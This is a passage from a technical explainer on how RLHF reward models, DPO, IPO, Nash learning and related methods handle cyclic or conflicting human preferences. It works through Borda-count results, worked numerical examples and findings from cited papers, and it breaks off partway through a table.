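So far, showing a bad pair has done harm only in the round when it appears. In a recommendation system, it might also change what the user does next. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies a learner that makes H choices in sequence in each of T episodes. At each step, the learner is in one of S situations and shows two of K options, and the pair can affect which situation comes next. People's preferences can differ between situations and change between episodes.

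When the learner knows how its choices affect the next situation, the best achievable regret grows as

(H³ × S × K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. If the pair shown had no effect on what came next, H² would replace H³. The effect on later steps therefore multiplies the regret by H^(1/3), which doubles it for episodes of eight steps. If the learner also has to discover how its choices affect the next situation, this adds only terms that grow more slowly, as √T.

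The extra factor follows from the same balance as before. Tsuchiya and colleagues construct a case in which the informative comparisons also lead to worse situations for the rest of the episode, so each one adds about H times as much regret. If a comparison adds c to the regret instead of 1, the total becomes c × N + T/√N. The learner should then make fewer comparisons, and its smallest possible regret is c^(1/3) times as large.

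## What does a reward model learn from cyclic preferences?

The algorithms in the last section look for the Borda winner deliberately. Developers who train reward models on human comparisons usually have no voting rule in mind, but with enough data the Borda winner tends to get the highest reward anyway. Suppose that A, B, C and D are four responses to one prompt and that annotators compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.49 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.06 for C and −0.76 for D, which predict these preference probabilities:

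| Pair | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| A over C | 0.450 | 0.605 |
| A over D | 0.900 | 0.778 |
| B over C | 0.700 | 0.540 |
| B over D | 0.600 | 0.727 |
| C over D | 0.700 | 0.695 |

The reward model reverses the preference between A and C, and most of its other predictions are also inaccurate. But each response's errors cancel out. A's three probabilities average 0.650 in both columns, and the averages for B, C and D also match, which is why the rewards follow the Borda count.

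### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons for a prompt, and that they draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution. Let q(j) be the share of response j in that distribution. The Borda score of response i against this comparison distribution is

B(i) = Σ q(j) × p(i,j)

where the sum covers every response j, and a comparison of i with itself counts as a tie. If the reward model can give each response any score, then one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

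Training minimizes a loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. If we raise the reward r(i) slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to

Σ q(j) × [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i,j)]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. When the loss is as low as possible, this must be zero for every response, so

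Σ q(j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)) = B(i)

The left side is the reward model's predicted average for response i, and the right side is the actual average. Let f(t) be the predicted average for a response with reward t. Then f rises with t, because a higher reward improves the predicted chances against every opponent. Since f(r(i)) = B(i) for every response, the rewards must put the responses in the same order as the Borda scores, including ties. The proof does not assume that preferences are transitive.

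This result assumes that some set of rewards minimizes the loss. If one response always won, no set would, because training could keep reducing the loss by raising that response's reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty for large rewards. The penalty doesn't change how the rewards rank the responses if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

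The equality between predicted and real averages appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper on chess tournaments, and several researchers rediscovered or restated it over the following decades. According to Halpern and colleagues, they all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. In 2009, Lowell Anderson and three colleagues published a version close to the theorem above. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the result to RLHF.

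Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity or, for the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place, the building where she had just taught. The reward model averages over this context, so the theorem covers both groups and individuals.

### A symmetric cycle changes nothing

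In the symmetric cycle from earlier, each of A, B and C beats the next with probability 0.60. If all three appear equally often, they have equal Borda scores and equal rewards.

If the next stage of training works perfectly, it changes the probability that the language model gives each response y from π₀(y) to

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when developers push harder for high rewards. Equal rewards multiply every probability by the same factor, so nothing changes. If the original model gave A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the trained model does too.

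With limited data, the rewards won't be exactly equal. If annotators compare each pair 400 times, chance will typically make two of the rewards differ by about 0.08. With β = 10, this changes the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of about 2, and with β = 50 by a factor of about 55. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that random variation in training could push a language model towards one of the three responses in this way, even though that response is no better than the others.

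In the running example, the rewards differ even with unlimited data. If the original model gives all four responses equally often, training with β = 1 raises A's share from 25% to 37%. With β = 10, A reaches about 92%, while B falls to 6% and C to 1%, although 55% of people prefer C to A.

### How often does D have to appear?

A gets the highest reward only because D appears often enough as an opponent. Let d be D's share of the sampled responses, with A, B and C sharing the rest equally. The Borda scores of A and B are:

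- A: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.45) × (1 − d)/3 + 0.90 × d
- B: (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.70) × (1 − d)/3 + 0.60 × d

B leads by 0.05 × (1 − d)/3 on the first part, and A leads by 0.30 × d on the second. A is therefore ahead overall if

0.90 × d > 0.05 × (1 − d)

which means that d must be more than 1/19, or about 5.3%. If D's share is below 1/19, B gets the highest reward, and if it is exactly 1/19, A and B tie. C's score is below A's for every value of d.

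Developers can cross this threshold without intending to. If they remove obviously bad responses before annotators see them, D disappears and B comes first. B also comes first if the responses come from a better language model that produces D only 4% of the time.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings, and each wording counts as a separate response. If all the responses appear equally often, two paraphrases of C put B ahead of A, as two exact copies did earlier.

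These changes in the winner may do little harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) considers how useful the trained model is to people on average. If the training responses come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful as the best possible one. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme.

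### Retraining can go in circles

Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the latest model's responses. In the running example, the model trained with β = 10 gives A about 92% of the time, so responses are now compared mostly against A. C does best against A, and the new Borda scores are 0.53 for C, 0.51 for A and 0.41 for B. The next reward model therefore puts C first. B does best against C, and A does best against B, so with strong enough optimization, repeated rounds would keep switching the model's usual response from A to C to B and back to A.

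*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart, proves that this kind of retraining can settle only where every response the model still gives has the same reward. This is trivially true if the model gives only one response. In the running example, it is also true if the model gives A, B and C in the ratio 4 to 1 to 2, as the maximal lottery does. Each response then wins half its comparisons on average, so the reward model gives all three the same reward.

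### Leaving out a comparison

The Borda theorem requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

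This can decide the winner completely. If annotators compare only two of the three pairs in the cycle, the reward model can fit both exactly, and any of the three responses can come first:

| Pairs that annotators compare | Order of the rewards |
|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C |
| B with C, C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B |

More data on the same two pairs wouldn't help.

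A perfect fit can also result from how developers construct the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. For example, a developer might label every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak model as rejected. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. The Bradley-Terry model would fit these data even if people's preferences among the responses were cyclic, because the labels depend only on which model wrote each response.

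### Different preferences, identical rewards

When annotators compare every pair equally often, the rewards depend only on each response's average, so many different preference matrices lead to the same rewards. Each population below has the same preferences about D as in the running example:

| Population | A over B | B over C | C over A | Majorities among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | The original cycle |
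| **2** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | A much stronger cycle |
| **3** | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.43 | B beats both A and C |

All three populations produce rewards of 0.49, 0.22, 0.06 and −0.76. We can't tell from the rewards whether there is a cycle, how strong it is, or even whether a majority prefers A to B. In the third population, B is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats D, but A still gets the highest reward. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that RLHF doesn't always choose a Condorcet winner. It does if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, because the rewards then reproduce the preferences exactly.

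The rewards also can't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an option x of 0.8 or more is worth 2x to half the people and nothing to the other half. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than option 0.5, but its Borda score is 0.50, while option 0.5 scores 0.60. The rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values.

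They also trained reward models on a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then checked how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, using "jailbreak" prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
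|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of data falls between the other two on each measure. This fits the idea that the reward averages over conflicting standards, although the result doesn't test the Borda theorem directly.

The size of a reward gap can depend on how developers collect the data, too. A second paper by Pukdee and colleagues, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), studies a common method in which a language model writes N responses and a judge picks the best, which developers then pair with a rejected one. Assume that the responses have a true ranking, that there are many of them, and that the rejected one is drawn separately at random. If one response is better than a share F of all responses and another is better than a share G, their rewards differ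 by about

(N − 1) × log(F/G)

The gap between a response better than 90% of the others and one better than 45% is about 0.7 with N = 2 and 4.9 with N = 8. The larger gap doesn't mean that anyone prefers the first response more strongly.

### Lost detail and unresolvable disagreement

In practice, a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the reward from those numbers. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward, so the model can't always score responses independently.

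Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, X, Y and Z, where X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. Suppose, for instance, that X cites a source, Y is brief, and Z is brief and cites a source. If the embedding records only whether a response cites a source, X and Z must get the same reward, so the model predicts a tie between them even though Z wins two thirds of the time. If the embedding also records brevity, the model can distinguish all three responses but still can't fit the preferences. Reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but the log-odds here add up to 3 × log 2, so no rewards can match these probabilities.

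To measure both problems, Dong and colleagues start with the excess loss, which is how much higher the reward model's loss is than that of a model that knows every preference probability. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, σ(r(i) − r(j)))

KL(a, b) is the extra loss from predicting probability b when the true probability is a, and p̃ is the average preference probability over pairs with the same embedding. The first part is the loss from detail missing in the embedding. The second is the loss from preferences that no single score per response can fit, plus any error from choosing the scores badly.

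In the example with X, Y and Z, the best possible prediction for every pair is 0.5 with either embedding, and the excess loss is about 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses. With the first embedding, all of this loss comes from lost detail. The second embedding is richer but doesn't reduce the loss, which now comes entirely from unresolvable disagreement.

Dong and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is general. As an embedding becomes more detailed, the loss from missing information can only shrink, while the loss from unresolvable disagreement can grow as hidden cycles become visible. They tested this on three datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of AI responses in conversations). In each, more detailed embeddings lost less information but left more unresolvable disagreement. The total excess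 loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Cycles alone don't explain the last result. A reward model with a more detailed embedding can produce any rewards that a coarse one allows, because it can give the same score to responses that it could distinguish. With unlimited data and perfect training, more detail therefore can't increase the total. When the total did rise, the likely causes are imperfect fitting or how the researchers assigned the scores. The results give good reason to expect that extra detail will stop helping at some point, but little reason to make reward models less detailed.

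Like the remainder in a least-squares fit, the second part of the loss can be positive even when there is no cycle.

### Rewards that contradict everyone

If everybody prefers one response to another, and each person has a ranking, the preferred response has the higher Borda score. Anyone who ranks the worse one above some third response must rank the better one above it too, so the better one does at least as well against every opponent. A reward model with free scores therefore respects unanimous preferences. (If everyone has the same cyclic preferences, no ranking can respect them all.)

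This guarantee can fail when the rewards must follow a formula. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for linear reward models, which multiply each number in a fixed embedding by a weight and add up the results. In their example, each response has two features. One group of people likes both features, while the other dislikes the first and doesn't care about the second. For some group sizes, the best-fitting reward depends almost entirely on the first feature. Both groups would prefer a response with slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, but the reward model gives it a lower score.

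Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show why this happens in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using a simpler case with only one person. The table gives numbers that fit this case. The person values a response at half its first feature plus its second. The reward model's two weights can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the best-fitting weights are about 1.00 and 0.06.

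| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Q** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R** | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers R to Q, but the reward model ranks Q higher. P differs from both Q and R mainly in the first feature, so giving that feature nearly all the weight improves the fit on two comparisons out of three. The third comparison, between Q and R, involves such a small difference that getting it wrong worsens the fit only slightly.

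The limit on the weights is essential because larger weights would let the model fit all three comparisons. Real training may have no such limit, but disagreement between people also keeps the weights small. When some people prefer one response and others prefer the other, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can fail too. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a case with three voters in which the reward contradicts a unanimous preference. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, fixed width, and bounded parameters.

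These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. The examples also use more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Developers often train the embedding too, which makes the model even more flexible. Large groups are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and being harmless, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is better by every principle.

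Dai and Fleisig point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that a reward model, unlike a voting rule, must also score options that nobody has compared. It needs some kind of formula to do this, so the theorem about free scores describes the goal of training more than the behavior of any particular reward model.

### Labels by majority vote

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If the majority always wins, every preference probability becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of opponents it beats. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule rather than Borda's, as Halpern and colleagues note.

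In the running example, A, B and C tie under this rule, so they would get equal rewards, far above D's. The trained language model would learn to avoid D but produce A, B and C in the same proportions as before.

A small panel has a weaker effect because its majority is still partly random. With three annotators, C beats A 57.5% of the time instead of 55%, and B beats C 78.4% of the time instead of 70%. A still has the highest Borda score, at 0.68, and gets the highest reward. Only a large panel would bring the three rewards close together.

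Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice when it violates so many standard conditions for voting rules. They show that RLHF respects majorities if only one annotator labels each pair. A response that beats all the others then gets the highest reward, and if the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it. One explanation is that with a single label, the annotator's choice is the majority, so every probability is again 0 or 1.

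But one person's choice may not match the population's. In the third population above, B would beat A, C and D in a vote of everyone. If one random person labels each pair, B wins all three comparisons only 18% of the time. The argument also depends on the reward model treating each pair separately. If it gives similar responses similar scores, it effectively averages many people's labels on similar pairs. The probabilities are then between 0 and 1 again, and the result is closer to the Borda count.

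### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the reward with

r(y) = (1/β) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

which is positive if training has made response y more likely and negative if it has made y less likely. Dong and colleagues call this the implicit reward and show that their split of the excess loss applies to it too. The Borda theorem also carries over. With unlimited data and a language model that can give each response any probability, the Borda winner's probability rises by the largest factor. A symmetric cycle again changes nothing.

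Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, is even closer to the Borda count. It replaces the logistic formula with least squares, fitting the difference in log(π/π₀) between two responses to +β/2 when the first wins and −β/2 when it loses. This is the method that Jiang and colleagues showed gives Borda scores, so the solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β × B(y)) / Z

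IPO therefore uses the Borda score itself as the reward, while DPO uses a reward that only gives responses the same order. The difference matters most when one response always wins. Suppose X always beats Y and both appear equally often. DPO's implicit reward for X can grow without limit, so Y's probability falls towards zero whatever the value of β. IPO uses Borda scores of 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y, so with β = 1 it multiplies the ratio of X's probability to Y's by only about 1.6.

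In the running example, if the original model gives the four responses equally often and β = 10, the model trained with IPO gives A 51% of the time, B 27%, C 19% and D 3%. The model trained with DPO gives A about 92% of the time, because DPO's implicit rewards are further apart than the Borda scores.

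## How can training on human feedback handle preferences that have no ranking?

The methods in the last section usually rank A first in the running example, although 55% of people prefer C to A. Developers who want a different result can change which responses people compare or ask each person more than one question. They can also train a model that predicts the result for each pair instead of scoring each response, or train the language model towards a maximal lottery instead of a single winner.

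### Choosing which responses to compare

A reward model tends to rank responses by their Borda scores, so adding near-duplicates of one response can change which response comes first. In the running example, adding two extra wordings of C puts B ahead of A.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving each response a weight. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method treats responses as points in a space where similar ones are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If A, B, C and D each occupy a quarter of the space, the three wordings of C split C's quarter between them. A then scores 0.613 and B 0.550, the same as with one copy of C.

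Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes any reward. The proof assumes that people's preferences change smoothly across the embedding space. This assumption can fail if a correct answer and a wrong one differ by a single digit, because an embedding may place them almost together. Developers also still have to decide which responses count as similar. That decision can change the winner, because the weights determine how much D counts and so whether A or B comes first.

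Developers can also choose the comparison distribution to favor a particular kind of winner. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this for IPO, the training method that uses Borda scores as rewards. They prove that no fixed distribution puts the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one, but that for each such set, some distribution does. For example, if nearly every comparison is against the Condorcet winner, the winner scores about one half, because it is mostly compared with copies of itself, and all the other responses score below one half. But developers would have to know the winner before collecting data this way. A badly chosen distribution can also do harm. If nearly all comparisons in the running example were against B, D would score about 0.40 and C about 0.30, so D would rank above C.

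Research on dueling bandits suggests that comparing only good responses with one another may not reveal which is best against a wider field, although the researchers did not apply this idea to reward models. In the hard case behind the T^(2/3) limit, good options all tie with one another, and only comparisons with bad options show which has the highest Borda score. A language model will produce fewer bad responses as it improves, so developers who want the Borda winner against a broad field should keep some weaker responses in the data. They can pay annotators to compare these instead of showing bad responses to users.

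### Recording disagreement

A single score also does not show how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. A reward model trained on their comparisons would give this information a low score, even though some students need it to afford college.

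To make such cases visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, response i has an average score μ(i) and a spread σ(i), and the model predicts

p(i,j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This version can't represent a cycle, because it predicts that a majority prefers whichever response has the higher average. Another version, called categorical, gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores. It can represent some cycles, for the same reason that the broker's three portfolios beat one another in a circle.

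Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the Anthropic data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. For the first version, this share was 89% with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data, but 53% with both. The lower share revealed that the combined data contained conflicting standards, even though the model's training data did not include which standard each annotator used.

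They then tried scoring each response cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average. All the models in this table learned from the combined data:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Average and spread** | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| **Average and spread, cautious** | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| **Categorical** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
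| **Categorical, cautious** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when they used average scores. Caution suits this problem because a response that is helpful but dangerous should lose. In other settings, it could penalize any response that a few people strongly dislike, including a good answer to a controversial question.

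### Asking each person more than one question

Answers from the same person to related questions could distinguish a group of people with different rankings from people who share one noisy cycle, but most datasets don't record them. In the running example, 15 of the 100 people prefer both C to A and A to B, because only 15 rank the options in the order C, A, B. If instead everyone had the same cyclic preferences and answered each question independently, with the probabilities in the table, 33% of people (0.55 × 0.60) would give both answers. With one answer per person, the two populations would look identical.

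A second answer from each person can also help developers who care about how satisfaction is spread. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. With only one comparison per person, developers can't make this choice because they can't tell indifference from an even split. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population under certain conditions, such as when people's values depend on known features of the responses. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve something similar.

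Developers could also train several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that finds a small set of reward models whose votes match the observed preference probabilities. In the running example, four models with 45, 25, 15 and 15 votes would reproduce the probabilities among A, B and C exactly. The method wouldn't work for preferences that no mixture of rankings can reproduce.

Some information can't come from comparisons at all. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that must use the same strategy for several questions because it can't tell them apart. These numbers follow one of their examples:

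| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| **Unusual** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| **Careful** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The careful strategy is the most valuable overall, but it never comes first, so the Borda count chooses the quick one. Zhao and colleagues prove that any training method can end up far from the best result, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, and that the possible loss grows with the number of strategies. They conclude that people should also score responses. But people's scores are unreliable too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters gave very different scores to nearly identical items.

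### Modeling pairs instead of scores

A model that takes both responses as input can predict any set of preference probabilities, including a cycle, but it has to be run separately on every pair. General preference models process each response once, turning it into a short list of numbers. They can then use these lists to quickly calculate the preference probability for any pair.

The simplest version places each response on a circle. The log-odds of i over j are

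c × sin(angle from i to j)

where c is a constant and angles run counterclockwise. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart and c is 0.47, each beats the next with probability 0.60. A response on the circle beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses that form a cycle never fit within half a turn, so no other response can beat all three, or lose to all three as D does.

Longer lists of numbers make room for such responses, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length, some cycle still leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

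log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part

The reward can put D below A, B and C, while the cyclic part describes how those three beat one another. HodgeRank splits preferences in a similar way, but Huang and colleagues' model learns both parts from the text of the responses, so it can also compare new responses. In practice, the cyclic part also learns some of the ranking, so the separation isn't perfect.

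Huang and colleagues tested their hybrid model on cycles of three responses, which they constructed from UltraFeedback's ratings of several qualities, plus a fourth response that beat all three. The model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a general preference model. Because the cycles were constructed, this result does not show that people's preferences contain them.

They also trained models on about 80,000 real preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses:

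| Language model used | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2B** | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

On the larger model, an ordinary reward model did as well as the general preference model, and the hybrid's lead was less than one percentage point. Small design changes made differences of similar size. For example, removing one constraint from a larger version of the hybrid raised its score to 71.25%. Picking the best of four responses also doesn't test whether a model predicts cycles correctly, so the gain may come from something other than better prediction of cycles.

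Huang and colleagues used these models to train a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B. It won 52.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained with the hybrid and 48.8% when trained with Bradley-Terry. But a GPT model, not a person, judged the comparisons, and the hybrid version also used a different training schedule.

### Training towards a lottery

A model that compares pairs of responses can predict a cycle, but developers still have to decide which responses the language model should give when there is one. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the language model to give responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. For a single prompt, with no penalty for changing the original model, the result is the maximal lottery, which picks responses at random with probabilities set so that no single response beats it on average.

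The best argument for this comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They ask how much less people could value the trained model's responses, on average, than those of the best possible model. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that a user chooses x over y with probability

σ(k × (u(x) − u(y)))

where u is the value to that user, σ is the logistic function, and a larger k means more consistent choices. Users may disagree with one another, so their majorities can cycle, but each user's values form a ranking. With unlimited data and no penalty for changing the original model, Gölz and colleagues prove these limits on the ratio between the best possible average value and the actual one:

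| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit for the maximal lottery | Limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| **5** | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| **10** | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limit for the Borda winner is the square of the limit for the lottery. The Borda winner's actual worst case may be better than its limit, but it is always worse than the lottery's worst case, and it is at least about k when k is large.

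The proof is short. A user's chance of choosing the better response rises quickly for small differences in value and then levels off. Because of this shape, for any two responses x and y with average values W(x) and W(y),

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ k × (W(x)/4 − m × W(y))

where m = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response, so if x is drawn from the lottery and y is the best response, the left side can't be negative on average. Rearranging gives

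W(best) / W(lottery) ≤ 1/(4m)

which is 2.53 for k = 5. The proof for the Borda winner needs this kind of step twice, because it compares the winner and the best response through their results against other opponents, and so it squares the limit.

If each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a better limit than the lottery's when there are many responses. Suppose k is 5 and one response is worth 1 to 9.2% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other response is worth nothing to those 9.2% and 0.04 to everyone else. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so nobody can tell from the data which response is special, even though it is worth 0.092 on average and the others only 0.036.

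The lottery's advantage can be larger when training must keep the language model close to the original. Nash learning then has the same limit, measured against the best model that is equally close, but the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with k. This happens when people mostly compare responses with one that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then learns how well the common responses do against that rare one, not which of them people value most. However, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that the loss is moderate unless the distribution of compared responses differs greatly from the original model's. All these figures describe the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on ordinary data.

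### When training never settles

Finding the lottery can be difficult because repeated training can go in circles, as in the last section. Chen and colleagues prove when repeated rounds of IPO oscillate on a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. Let λ be the share of responses for comparison that come from the latest model, and let β be the strength of training, as before. Let α measure how closely the reference model, which limits how far each round can move, follows the latest one, from 0 if it never changes to 1 if developers replace it every round. The model keeps oscillating instead of settling on equal probabilities if

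α² + (a × β × λ)² / 3 > 1

If each response beats the next with probability 0.60 and all the comparisons use the latest model's responses, the thresholds are:

| How closely the reference follows (α) | Training oscillates if β is above |
|---|---|
| **0** | 17.3 |
| **0.5** | 15.0 |
| **0.9** | 7.5 |
| **1** | 0 |

Developers can prevent this by training less strongly, keeping an older reference model, or mixing in responses from a fixed source. Chen and colleagues proved that training always settles if these measures are strong enough. But the measures also keep the model closer to its starting point, which may not be what people prefer.

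Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with preferences they built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. For each pair of responses, they picked a quality such as helpfulness or verbosity at random and compared the ratings for it. This produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 with a strong ranking. These counts don't measure how often people's preferences cycle, because the random choice of quality created the cycles.

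Some Nash learning methods have the same problem. Huang and colleagues describe one in which each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its chance of beating the current model. This update is the same as IPO's with α and λ both equal to 1, so it would never settle on a symmetric cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that their own version approaches the right lottery, but the proof applies to the average of the models from all rounds, so developers who keep only the last model don't get that guarantee.

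### Giving an answer and then a better one

Pásztor and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need a random choice. In their method, Stackelberg learning, a "leader" gives a response, and a "follower" sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. The leader learns to choose a response that is hard to improve on. With no penalty for changing the original model, this is the response whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin, so the leader follows the minimax voting rule. In the running example, the leader gives A. The follower replies with C, and if the user keeps asking, it gives B and then A.

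This is useful for someone who can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose that A, B and C form a symmetric cycle and that a user's favorite is A. The table shows the user's chance of seeing A if the leader's first response is random:

| Responses seen | Maximal lottery | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33% | 33% |
| **2** | 56% | 67% |
| **3** | 70% | 100% |

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, using a preference model learned from human ratings as the judge. The leader's responses and those from Nash learning each won half of their comparisons with each other, and both won about 61% of comparisons with RLHF. The follower beat the leader 60.5% of the time. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, because when the Nash model revised its own responses, the new ones won only 49.3% of the time.

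In a larger test, the follower won 44.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 8.8% for the original model. But it followed precise instructions correctly 61.9% of the time, down from 67.5%. A user who needs the follower's response also has to wait for two answers instead of one. Because the leader follows the minimax rule, it can choose a response that loses narrowly to every other response, as minimax can in an election.

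### Do people want random answers?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A maximal lottery would deliberately vary the substance of an answer when people's preferences cycle. Halpern and colleagues think this variety can be valuable in creative work, where models trained on one reward tend to repeat a few popular responses. Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable when people need consistent and reliable answers. For example, someone who asks twice how to treat a burn shouldn't get conflicting advice because the annotators disagreed.

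A lottery also doesn't necessarily give more people what they want. Of the 100 people in the running example, 45 rank A first, 25 rank B first and 30 rank C first. If a model always gives A, 45% of them get their favorite. The maximal lottery gives everyone some chance of getting their favorite, but on average only 38% get it. If a model has some information about the user, it can do better by giving different people different answers.

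Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this idea with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to check how satisfied six overlapping groups would be. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best possible lottery for that group by the average rating it actually got. The highest ratio shows how the worst-served group did:

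| Method | Ratio for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| **One Nash lottery for everyone** | 1.28 |
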